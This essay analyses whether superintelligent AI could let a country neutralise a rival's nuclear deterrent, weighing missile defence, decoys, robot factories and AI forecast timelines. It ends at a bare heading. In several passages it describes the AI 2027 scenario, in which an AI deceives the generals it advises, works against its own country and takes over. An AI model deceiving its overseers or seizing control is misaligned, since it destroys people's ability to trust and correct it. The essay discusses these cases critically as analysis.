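An intercontinental missile's warhead arrives about twice as fast as one fired from Iran at Israel. It spends about 20 minutes in space, where a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it down. A missile can therefore release dozens of balloons as decoys along with its warheads, and an interceptor has to pick the right object. Better analysis could find small differences in temperature or movement between them, but the attacker can respond by putting the warhead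 inside a balloon too. Air resistance separates the balloons from the warheads when they re-enter the atmosphere, but by then the defender has only about a minute left.

Pimpale reports that the United States has 44 interceptors for intercontinental missiles, each 55 percent accurate. If every shot succeeded or failed independently, firing six interceptors at a warhead would stop it more than 99 percent of the time. At six per warhead, the current force could cover only seven warheads, but 300 interceptors could cover 50. Large numbers can therefore make up for mediocre accuracy, as Aschenbrenner assumes.

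Decoys greatly increase the number of interceptors required. If a missile releases one warhead and 50 decoys that the defender can't tell apart from it, firing six interceptors at every object would take 306. A missile carrying several warheads and a few hundred decoys would require thousands. Aschenbrenner's figure is about what a defender would need to shoot at everything.

The interceptors also have to be in the right place. Pimpale proposes keeping tens of thousands of them in orbit, as in Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s that was too expensive to carry out. He notes that the United States is already pursuing a similar system, Golden Dome. Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released any decoys. But the engines burn for only a few minutes, and most of the interceptors would be over other parts of the Earth during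 that time.

Pimpale estimates that this constellation would eventually have about 100,000 interceptors. If one in a thousand were close enough to reach a given launch site in time, 100 would be available. That might be enough to stop a few scattered missiles that survived a first strike. A dozen missiles fired by a submarine from one spot within a few minutes would be harder to stop, because the same 100 interceptors would have to handle all of them.

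Whether missile defence is affordable depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out what the other side spends. Pimpale gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. Aschenbrenner's million interceptors would then cost $100 billion instead of $10 trillion, a large but possible sum for the United States.

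This reversal requires one side's costs to fall while the other's stay the same. In the race ending of AI 2027, both countries have superintelligent engineers, so missiles improve along with interceptors. If AI made everything ten times cheaper for both, the missile in Pimpale's example would cost $100,000 and the interceptor $1 million, and the defender would be no better off. Decoys make the cost comparison worse for the defender even when it has the better AI, because a balloon costs far less than anything that can reach it in space.

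### The robot economy

Aschenbrenner expects people to run factories at first, then AI systems to direct human workers, and finally robots to do all the work. Situational Awareness explains that factories don't already multiply without limit because the number of workers stays about the same, so each new machine adds less than the last. Robots would remove this constraint, since a factory could produce its own workforce. Aschenbrenner imagines self-replicating factories quickly covering the Nevada desert.

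He also cites a table, based on the work of the economist Robin Hanson, that shows the world economy doubling every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 860 years under farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth has sped up enormously before, but this doesn't show that it will do so again, so his case has to depend mostly on the argument about labour.

Situational Awareness suggests growth of 30 percent a year or more, and "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". The chapter containing the nuclear claim is more cautious and calls growth in the tens of percent a year plausible. If a country's lead lasted two years, its economy would grow to 1.7 times its original size at 30 percent a year, or 16 times if it doubled twice a year. Only the faster rate would come close to transforming military production through growth alone, although a government could also convert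 existing factories.

In AI 2027, the robot economy begins with the conversion of car factories. In the slowdown ending, the United States makes about a million cars a month in early 2028. OpenBrain starts buying a tenth of the car factories, which might produce 100,000 robots a month, and production of all kinds of robots is projected to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. In the race ending, production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028. A fully independent robot economy in that ending would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster.

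Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare this to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume conversion would be about five times faster with a million superintelligences in charge, which they call a reasonable but very uncertain guess. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the AI could phone existing workers to tell them which part to install where, while talking to every supplier at the same time.

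Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the doubling time by comparing Tesla's Shanghai factory with the Empire State Building. The skyscraper weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The factory has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 590,000 tons. It produces 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. It therefore produces its own weight in cars in less than five months, and probably sooner, since a tall building needs heavier supports.

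This calculation is weak because the Shanghai factory does only the last part of the work. Its steel, batteries and computer chips come from other plants, which depend in turn on mines and power stations. A robot economy would have to reproduce all of these, and a chip factory is much harder to copy than an assembly line. Allowing a year for doubling leaves some margin for this, but the weight of the cars doesn't show how much margin is needed. The authors also mention that some plants and insects double in weeks. That shows fast reproduction is physically possible, but not how soon engineers could achieve it. The authors don't expect raw materials to run out, because superintelligences would find new deposits and design robots to mine the seabed.

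The group still expects very fast growth in its later work. Rodriguez and Cox write that even the deliberate slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A* would involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year".

Neither AI 2027 nor Situational Awareness explains how general-purpose robots would become working interceptors. If factories making a million robots a month switched a tenth of their capacity to interceptors, and each interceptor took as much capacity as a robot, they would make a million interceptors in ten months. But an interceptor needs a rocket motor, a sensor that works in space and a great deal of testing, and a car factory is not set up for any of these. In the race ending of AI 2027, most of the new capacity goes into building more factories, and only part of the rest goes into weapons. The robot economy supports the claim that a country could make a very large number of interceptors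 once somebody had designed one that worked, but it is little evidence that an interceptor could tell a warhead from a decoy balloon.

### How many warheads get through

These partial successes must combine to stop almost every warhead from reaching the attacker's territory. Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads, a disarming strike destroys 95 percent of them, and interceptors stop 90 percent of the remaining 50. On average, five still arrive. The table shows how that number changes as each method improves.

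| Destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99% | 90% | 1 | 37% |
| 95% | 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

In the first row, each warhead has a 0.5 percent chance of surviving both stages, so the chance that none arrives is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or less than 1 percent. In the last row, each of the two systems works 99 percent of the time against an enemy trying to defeat it, and the attacker still has about a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city.

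All these figures assume that what happens to one warhead is independent of what happens to the others. Real warheads share submarines, silos and bases, so one strike can destroy many at once. Suppose the 1,000 warheads are on ten submarines with 100 each, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each submarine. About 60 percent of the time it would sink all ten and no warheads would arrive. Otherwise at least one submarine would escape, and interceptors that stop 90 percent of warheads would let through about ten from each submarine that escapes. The average is still five, but the attacker would now be hit either by none or by about ten or more. A leader willing to gamble might prefer these odds, but one who cared most about avoiding the worst outcome would not.

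A flaw shared by every interceptor is worse for the attacker than ordinary misses. If the last row of the table included a 5 percent chance that the rival's decoys fool every interceptor, all the surviving warheads would arrive in that case, ten on average. The chance that none arrives would fall only from 90 to 86 percent, but the average number arriving would rise from 0.1 to about 0.6. Building more interceptors of the same design would not reduce the 5 percent chance, because the decoys would fool them too. Thousands of interceptors per missile would therefore protect a country far better from ordinary misses than from a shared flaw.

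### Six requirements for a disarming strike

Pimpale lists six requirements an attacker would have to meet at the same time. AI 2027 and Situational Awareness each address only some of them.

| Requirement | Situational Awareness | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the rival launching on warning | Only through general claims about hacking and decapitation | Only as a worry about a "blind and defenseless" opponent |
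| Find and destroy submarines | Better sensors find them, but nothing explains how to sink them in time | Undersea drones, in a footnote |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | One parenthesis about finding them, and sabotage by drones | No specific method |
| Destroy all the silos | Only sabotage by drones, without mentioning silos | No specific method |
| Intercept the missiles that survive | Better sensors and thousands of interceptors per missile | New interceptors, but also missiles that are harder to intercept |
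| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Not discussed | Not discussed |

The gap for silos is surprising because they are the easiest targets to find. But Pimpale notes that they have the fastest reaction time of any nuclear force and the hardest communications to disrupt. So an attacker whose AI could find every submarine would still have to destroy the silos within minutes.

The nuclear taboo is the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons even when doing so might benefit them. During the Cold War, planners expected fallout from even a perfect disarming strike to kill tens of millions of people in the target country. Pimpale thinks better aim could weaken the taboo. If a missile landed within metres of a silo, a very small warhead could destroy it with little or no fallout. He estimates that such an attack might kill tens of thousands instead of millions, and observes that countries have been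 willing to start wars on that scale.

Small warheads, though, would require the attacker to know exactly where each missile truck is when the warhead lands, because bombarding the area around a truck takes large explosions or a great many small ones. Aschenbrenner's drones would avoid this problem if they could disable the weapons without a nuclear explosion, which may be why he doesn't discuss the taboo on using nuclear weapons. He would still have to explain how the attacker deals with any weapons the drones miss.

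Pimpale's list leaves out bombers. In his longer essay, he describes them as the third part of a typical nuclear force, able to take off at short notice and hard to intercept if they are stealthy or supersonic. Most sit on known airfields in peacetime, where a surprise attack could destroy them, but they could already be in the air during a crisis.

The list also treats the contest as one between two countries. Pimpale notes that NATO's members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. If China disarmed the United States, it might therefore still face British and French submarines, though he doesn't think either country would be certain to respond. An American attack on China would leave Russia's arsenal untouched, and Russian leaders would have just watched the United States disarm a nuclear power. The interceptors used against Chinese missiles would no longer be available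 to stop Russian ones.

### Weapons that interceptors can't reach

A country that expected its ballistic missiles to be intercepted could deliver a bomb in some other way. Submarines and bombers can launch nuclear cruise missiles, which fly too low for interceptors designed for space to hit. Russia has also developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to a coastal city. Other defences might stop these weapons, but the attacker would have to build those too.

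A nuclear power could also have an agent smuggle a warhead into a port or city before a war began, using the routes that Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine for small attack drones. One hidden warhead would be enough to ruin the "no significant casualties" standard, and missile interceptors could not stop it. But the plan would be extremely dangerous for the country that tried it, because it would lose direct control of a nuclear weapon and discovery could start the war it hoped to deter. The warhead would also need maintenance if it stayed hidden for years. Smuggling seems more plausible as a desperate government's last resort than as a normal part of its forces.

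Situational Awareness also raises the possibility of undetectable ways of delivering nuclear weapons, mosquito-sized drones carrying poison, and biological weapons that spread silently. It warns that such weapons could become cheap enough for terrorist groups. If so, a major power that had lost its missiles could probably get them too, and would have a strong motive to use them. An attacker would therefore need to be confident that its rival could not retaliate by any means, including ones neither side had seen before.

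### Confidence and acceptable damage

Even an attacker with excellent weapons would have trouble knowing whether they were good enough. It could test an interceptor against its own missiles and practise following its own submarines. But it couldn't test the whole attack without starting the war, because that would require the rival's real submarines, decoys, commanders and emergency orders.

Each part would also need many tests. An engineer needs about 300 tests in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident that an interceptor fails less than 1 percent of the time. Cheap rockets from robot factories would make 300 tests affordable, though the rival would see many of them. The tests would also have to use decoys like the rival's, and the rival keeps their design secret. A superintelligence could run millions of simulations instead, but running more of them would not correct the error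 if they modelled the wrong decoys.

A small mistake in the estimate would greatly increase the risk. Suppose the president's advisers say that the disarming strike and the interceptors will each work 99 percent of the time. If they are right about the strike but the interceptors work only 90 percent of the time, the chance of escaping without a single nuclear explosion would be 37 percent instead of 90. In the race ending of AI 2027, the generals would have a more basic reason to doubt such estimates, because the AI that advises them about Chinese weapons is working against them.

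Pimpale discusses two ways of using the capability. A country could prepare in secret and attack without warning, for example by disguising nuclear weapons in orbit as a data centre, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Secrecy would give the rival little chance to adapt, but it would rule out open testing, and the plan could collapse if a spy discovered it. Alternatively, the country could display what it had built and demand surrender, though this would show the rival what it needed to defeat. The threat might win without killing anyone, and it might work even if the country wasn't certain of success, as long as the rival believed it.

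How much certainty a government needs depends on how much damage it would accept. Pimpale uses a looser standard than Aschenbrenner's promise of few casualties. He writes that success depends partly on whether the attacker would tolerate losing "a city or two", and thinks authoritarian governments and countries already at war might be more willing to accept this. An average of five arriving warheads, as in the first row of the table, would fail even this standard, though the average of one in the second row might meet it.

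The Cuban missile crisis suggests how cautious a leader can be. In October 1962 the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and American aircraft had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy's generals told him an air strike would probably not destroy all the missiles they knew about, and he chose a naval blockade. This is only one case, and Kennedy had an alternative that seemed likely to work. A president who believed China was about to become able to disarm America might take a much greater risk, because waiting would seem dangerous too.

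## The dates implied and the time a rival would have

How long a president could wait depends on how soon a disarming capability might arrive, and neither text gives a date for one. Aschenbrenner dates superintelligence and says how long a lead would need to be to prove decisive, but not when a country could neutralize its rival's deterrent. *AI 2027* gives a month or year for nearly every event in its story, but none of those events is a disarming strike.

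### The dates as first published

| | Aschenbrenner | *AI 2027*, race ending | AI 2027, slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do an AI researcher's job | 2027 | March 2027 for coding, August for all of it | The same |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| New weapons | The 2030s, with a century of progress in under a decade | Build-up in 2028, new interceptors in 2029 | Drones and missiles from May 2028 |
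| Old forces outclassed | Early 2030s, "probably", for the US arsenal | Late 2029, when AIs could overpower humanity | Not dated |
| How it ends | A deal with China, not dated | AI takeover in mid-2030 | Treaty in July 2028, China's government falls around 2030 |
| American lead | One to three years would be decisive, perhaps "mere months" | Two to three months | None in December 2027, then a small one |
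| A country can disarm a nuclear rival | Early to mid-2030s (inferred) | Not dated | Not dated |

AI 2027 and Situational Awareness state every date in the table except the one marked as inferred, though AI 2027's dates are events in a fictional scenario. The inferred date adds two of Aschenbrenner's figures in Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence by 2030 and allows a few more years for robots, because engineers would have to test them in the physical world and build the first ones before robots could staff the factories. Those factories would be needed to make billions of drones and thousands of interceptors per missile, so the force he describes would be ready in roughly 2032 to 2035. His closest forecast is that the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. That presumably includes the nuclear weapons, though an obsolete missile could still destroy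 a city if it reached its target.

AI 2027 dates its events to the month, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues were less sure of the timing than that suggests. Over the course of 2027, the scenario's AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating people at every task. They thought this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, it would take until the end of 2031, and at the fast end, about ten weeks. They also considered 2027 only the single most likely year for AGI, and they have since revised their forecasts.

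### How much a lead is worth

Aschenbrenner's longer leads fit his Gulf War comparison fairly well. If a century of military progress takes a decade, each year of lead equals ten years of ordinary progress, so two or three years would match the 20 to 30 years he credits to the coalition. Six months would equal only five years. His claim that "mere months" might be decisive relies on a different argument, that a few months into an intelligence explosion one side could have AI far beyond human level while the other side's is only about as capable as people. He also switches to weapons that need little manufacturing, such as hacking, small drone swarms and biological weapons, none of which would find a submarine.

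In *AI 2027*, China is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two to three months behind in the second half of 2027, after it steals Agent-2. By September 2027 OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, so a three-month lead amounts to about 13 years of algorithmic progress. But a shipyard or a missile test range would still have only three months to do its work.

A lead in research can also vanish when the leader runs out of improvements to find. In an example from a box in AI 2027, human researchers would have hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, so AI systems working 100 times faster would hit them after about 18 to 37 days. A rival that was three months behind, and almost as fast, would reach the same limits a few months later. The box is about algorithms, but weapons have limits too. If there is a limit to how well anyone can hear a quiet submarine, the leader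 will reach it first, and the rival's disadvantage will last only until it has caught up and rebuilt its equipment.

### Design, deployment and confidence

A country that has just built superintelligence has a very good research staff and the same weapons it had the week before. To get from there to a disarming strike, it has to pass through three intervals:

1. Design lasts from the arrival of superintelligence until somebody has a plan for a weapon that should work.
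2. Deployment lasts until enough of those weapons are built and in position.
3. Confidence lasts until the country's leaders trust the weapons enough to order an attack.

Aschenbrenner argues mostly that designing the weapons would take little time. His claim that AI could do a century of research in a few years is about how fast AI scientists could invent things. For deployment, he applies his general argument about robot factories to interceptors and drones. He gives rough quantities for both, but doesn't estimate how long it would take to build and position them. He doesn't discuss confidence.

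Kokotajlo and his colleagues mostly argue that deployment would be quick, based on their comparison with wartime factories. To date advances in AI itself, they estimate how long human researchers would need for each step, then shorten that by the speed-up they expect from automation. They make no such estimate for a weapon. In the race ending, new interceptors exist in 2029, so designing and deploying them takes one to two years after superintelligence. In the slowdown ending, the AI designs new robots at superhuman speed, but people still have to buy, assemble and move the equipment, and the narrator calls this physical work the bottleneck.

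The closest either text comes to giving a confidence interval is in AI 2027, after the AIs have already won. Consensus-1 waits "unusually long (by human standards)" before it attacks, both to make success more reliable and because it grows more powerful as it waits. It can wait because it has no rival. A country with a two-year lead would be in a much worse position, since every month it spent testing would give its rival another month to catch up.

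Human institutions may also be slow to use what they have. For *AI and International Security*, a paper published by OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior people in national security, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Aschenbrenner could reply that an army of robots needs much less retraining than an army of people. But a president would still have to decide whether to believe the robots' reports. In the race ending of AI 2027, the generals skip this step only because they trust an AI that is deceiving them.

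How confident an attacker must be depends on what it fears losing. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, pointed out that an AI can restore itself from backups, so it might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy were completely destroyed. The essay's author agreed that such an attacker would need a much smaller advantage, and added that a democratic United States would not attack China unless it was almost certain of escaping a catastrophic response. The United States, which Aschenbrenner wants to win, would therefore probably take the longest to become confident enough to attack.

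The three intervals must add up to less than the lead, or the rival will have its own superintelligence before the attack. The same essay cites the Trump administration's estimate that Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, would take three years to build, and treats that estimate as optimistic. The table below uses those three years for deployment and adds guesses of six months for design and a year for gaining confidence. The last column divides the deployment time by five, the speedup Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for converting car factories under superintelligent management.

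| | Construction at today's speed | Construction five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 months | 6 months |
| Deployment | 36 months | 7 months |
| Confidence | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | 54 months | 25 months |
| Head start left to a rival two years behind | 30 months | 1 month |
| Head start left to a rival three months behind | 51 months | 22 months |

The last two rows show how long the rival would have had its own superintelligence by the time of the attack. On these assumptions, Aschenbrenner's "couple years of lead" is about enough if AI speeds up construction as much as hoped, and far too short if it doesn't. The lead in AI 2027 is too short either way. This fits the story, in which neither country gets far enough ahead to disarm the other.

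The numbers are rough, and a rival would also need time to build defences with its new superintelligence. One month would hardly be enough for anything except software. But if the rival knew it was in danger, it could use the whole 25 months for responses that don't require superintelligence.

### Fifty years out of date before the first patrol

To show what a very short design interval would mean for a navy, Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would then be where people would otherwise have expected it to be in 2130.

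The US Navy plans to replace its Ohio-class ballistic-missile submarines with twelve Columbia-class submarines, each serving for 42 years. Pruet and colleagues calculate that before the last of the twelve goes on its first deployment, the science of finding submarines will be fifty years beyond where planners expected it to be when the class retires. Their figures imply a retirement date of around 2080. With research going ten times faster from 2030, searchers would make fifty years of progress by 2035, reaching the science expected in 2080 while shipyards were still building the class.

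The result doesn't depend much on research going ten times faster. If it went three times faster, searchers would reach the science otherwise expected in 2080 in about 2047. If it went only twice as fast, they would reach it in 2055, when the last submarines would still have some 25 years to serve. A submarine can stay hidden for four decades only if sensing improves slowly, so even a modest acceleration makes it less likely to stay hidden that long.

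The example is much weaker evidence about when anyone could find the submarines. Pruet and colleagues offer it as an illustration, avoid predicting timelines, and say that when and how AI will speed up militarily useful science is still an open question. A tenfold speedup is also generous for a field that depends on trials at sea. And the example covers only design. A country that knew in 2040 how to build the sensors of 2130 would still have to build them and spread them across an ocean. Large projects at sea can be slow, and one navy will take until the 2040s to deliver twelve submarines. If Sanchez is right that the sea hides the signals searchers need, even sensors a century more advanced might not detect a submarine.

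Research on hiding could also go ten times faster. The hunter would still have an advantage, because it can replace a sensor every few years, while a submarine launched in 2035 keeps its hull and most of its machinery for life. The navy's best responses would be changes that don't require a new submarine, such as different decoys, patrol areas, coatings and escorts.

### What a rival could do in the meantime

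A rival's time to prepare begins when it notices the danger, which could be well before superintelligence exists. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders commit to a national AI effort in mid-2026, about a year and a half before superintelligence in the race ending and roughly three years before the new interceptors. Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre in 2026 or 2027, at least three years before his date for superintelligence, and thinks Beijing will notice too. Neither government would know which weapon to prepare for, but some precautions help against nearly all of them.

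The rival's quickest response is to disperse its forces. Missile trucks can leave their garages within hours, and submarines that are ready for sea can leave port within days. This would take away the attacker's best opportunity, a surprise attack on forces at their bases. But a country can't keep everything dispersed for years, because crews need rest and submarines need maintenance. Its enemy might also mistake the dispersal for preparation to attack.

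A rival can also adopt launch on warning. China seems to be moving toward this, but it would first have to take most of its warheads out of storage and keep them mounted on missiles. It could probably do this in months, far less time than it takes to build a new class of submarine. Launch on warning increases the risk of launching by mistake, and fear of AI increases it further, because leaders who believe their rival has superhuman hackers have more reason to launch quickly and less reason to trust their warning systems.

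Building more weapons takes longer, but so does building defences against them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that three years of work on a missile shield would give a rival more than enough time to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished shield. It also estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 long-range missile, and many times that number for a modern missile that burns its fuel faster. If that is right, a rival could add missiles faster than the leader could add interceptors, unless AI made interceptors extremely cheap.

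### Sabotaging the leader's AI

A rival might prefer to stop the superintelligence before it designs anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, their report on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Pruet and colleagues summarize it, the report starts from the premise that states would find a rival's bid for unilateral dominance an unacceptable threat, and would also fear that the rival might lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened states to begin with spying and covert interference in training runs. If that failed, those states could attack the data centres or their power supplies, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. The leading state would hold back because it would know this.

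A country worried about its nuclear forces has reason to sabotage a rival's AI project early, before the design of a disarming force begins. At that stage its missiles and submarines can still retaliate, which protects it from a violent response. If it waits until a disarming force is in place, that protection may be gone. But satellites can't detect an intelligence explosion, so China would have to judge from spies and intercepted messages how close an American company was to one. In AI 2027, China loses its last spy inside OpenBrain in August 2027, four months before superintelligence.

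Sabotage can also help the country that is ahead. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, each country tries to hack the other's AI project, and American attacks slow DeepCent by 25 percent in December 2027 and by 40 percent in February 2028. At 40 percent, a year of work takes 20 months. OpenBrain suffers less because it has more computing power, so the sabotage helps widen its lead. Missile strikes on data centres would be harder to recover from, but they would be an open act of war.

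### Using AI for defence

A rival's most lasting response would be to use its own AI to protect its forces. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the general argument in *My response to AI 2027*, a 2025 post on his website. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. His main example is the scenario's biological attack in 2030. He argues that a world able to cover prairies with robot factories could also have fitted its buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors that detect infections early. He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion.

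Buterin doesn't discuss submarines, but his objection applies even more strongly to Aschenbrenner's nuclear passage, where the rival has no superintelligence. A Chinese AI somewhat weaker than the American one could search China's command software for flaws, design better decoys and watch missile garages for intruding drones. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept part of this objection for hacking. A footnote to their slowdown ending cites an older theory paper, which they take as predicting that cyberdefence will eventually gain the advantage as AI improves.

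The defender's AI could be worse than its opponent at almost everything and still do enough if it kept one submarine hidden, but it has to be loyal to the defender. In both endings of AI 2027, China's AI works against China, and a country that let such a system design its decoys would have no secret decoys. Buterin's argument therefore holds only if the rival has good AI and controls it.

### Whether deterrents only buy time

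*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear deterrent only delays defeat for countries without good AI. It draws on the Cold War, when long-range missiles, multiple warheads and hydrogen bombs could each have upset deterrence but arrived slowly enough for the other side to adapt. If the United States had had a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine, each country would have been strongly tempted to strike first. Superintelligence could bring changes of that size faster than a rival without AI could respond.

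The essay doesn't expect a sudden disarming strike to be the usual way to neutralize a rival's nuclear forces. It doubts that an attacker could ever be certain enough of finding every weapon, though it thinks an attacker might destroy most of them and stop the rest with defences. It also describes a route missing from Lalwani's list. The leading side could make a series of small demands, each too minor to justify nuclear war, and back them with overwhelming conventional forces, deniable sabotage and very persuasive propaganda. The rival would keep its missiles but never use them. The essay admits that this is dangerous because nobody can predict which demand would provoke a nuclear response, since political leaders sometimes tolerate a great deal and sometimes overreact to a small insult.

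Its verdict differs by country:

- China would probably keep its deterrent. It has its own AI industry, so it could use the time its missiles buy to make its forces harder to destroy, which would buy more time.
- Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI. The United States and China would outgrow it until its missiles were the only influence it had left, and it might eventually collapse as the Soviet Union did.
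- Smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries, so they would be the easiest to disarm or to dominate without a fight.

This reverses the usual ranking, in which Russia's huge arsenal makes it the hardest country to disarm. It also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument about China, because China is the rival he most wants to beat and the one best able to use the time.

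The case for Russia's defeat conflates losing power and influence with losing the nuclear deterrent. A country can become poor, isolated and unimportant and still be able to destroy the cities of anyone who invades it. North Korea has been in this position for years, and no foreign army marched on Moscow when the Soviet Union broke up. If "disempowered" means that a state loses its influence abroad but stays safe at home, the essay is describing the same outcome as Goldstein and Salib. The argument that Russia's deterrent itself would fail depends on the essay's other claim, that weapons technology would keep improving until Russian countermeasures no longer worked.

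That claim is plausible if progress is fast and continues for long enough. Netting, tunnels and decoys don't require AI, but they go out of date. At ten times the ordinary pace of research, a decoy that would have fooled an enemy for twenty years would fool it for two, and a country without AI would have to keep inventing replacements at the old speed. If progress slowed after a burst, as the essay also expects eventually, Russia would only need to survive the burst, and with thousands of warheads it could lose many and still retaliate.

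The essay allows that Russia could also get chips and advanced models from China. China would have a strong reason to supply them, since an American force that could disarm Russia would already have most of the practice it needed to disarm China.

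## What the authors have said since

The AI Futures Project has revised its AI forecast dates several times since it published AI 2027. It moved them later in 2025, then back towards 2027 in 2026. These revisions don't imply a new view of deterrence, since a forecaster who moves superintelligence from 2027 to 2030 may still expect it to find every submarine. They mainly affect when a country could start designing a disarming force.

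### The most likely year and the median

Kokotajlo and his colleagues disagreed from the start about when AGI would arrive. Alexander gave *Introducing AI 2027* the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In a reader Q&A on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, soon afterwards, one team member gave 2028 as Kokotajlo's median for AGI and about 2031 as the median of three others. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, Lifland explained that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo already expected events to happen about a year later than in the scenario.

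On 22 November 2025 the team added a note to *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 was their "modal (most likely) year" when they published in April 2025 and that their medians were somewhat later. These are compatible, because someone could give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other single year, and still think that AGI would probably come after 2028. The note clarifies the original forecast and concerns only dates.

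That same month, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, treated the change as a collapse. He wrote that even Kokotajlo now doubted AGI would arrive this decade, which was roughly right, since Kokotajlo's median in August 2025 was the end of 2029. But Marcus also wrote that AGI is not coming in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's median doesn't support that, because it leaves a substantial chance that AGI arrives before then.

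### Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2025 to 2026

The team has changed its milestones as well as its dates, so its forecasts are hard to compare. An *automated coder* is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI good enough that the company would make the same choice about its whole research staff.

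| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 percent chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

Some of these changes came from new calculations rather than new events. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the team's model since April 2025 pushed back its median for full coding automation by three to five years, mostly because of how it treats the automation of AI research. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's estimate earlier by more than a year, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

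Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler forecasting method. They estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and assume that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a gain that doubles every five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so these estimates imply an automated coder in May 2028.

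The forecast depends heavily on the starting speed-up. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a study by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time would delay the automated coder until about April 2030.

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of AI 2027. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028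 at 35 to 65 percent.

The new forecast is less secure than the authors' agreement suggests. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations have the superhuman researcher arriving between July 2027 and mid-2028, while the full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

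In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though "not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028.

Ramez Naam disagrees more sharply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He reports that at OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 would predict. His data come mostly from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not published comparable detail. METR's estimate is about Anthropic, so he and METR could both be right if Anthropic's AI is helping its researchers unusually well. The date of superintelligence depends most on the fastest company.

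### What happens to the military dates

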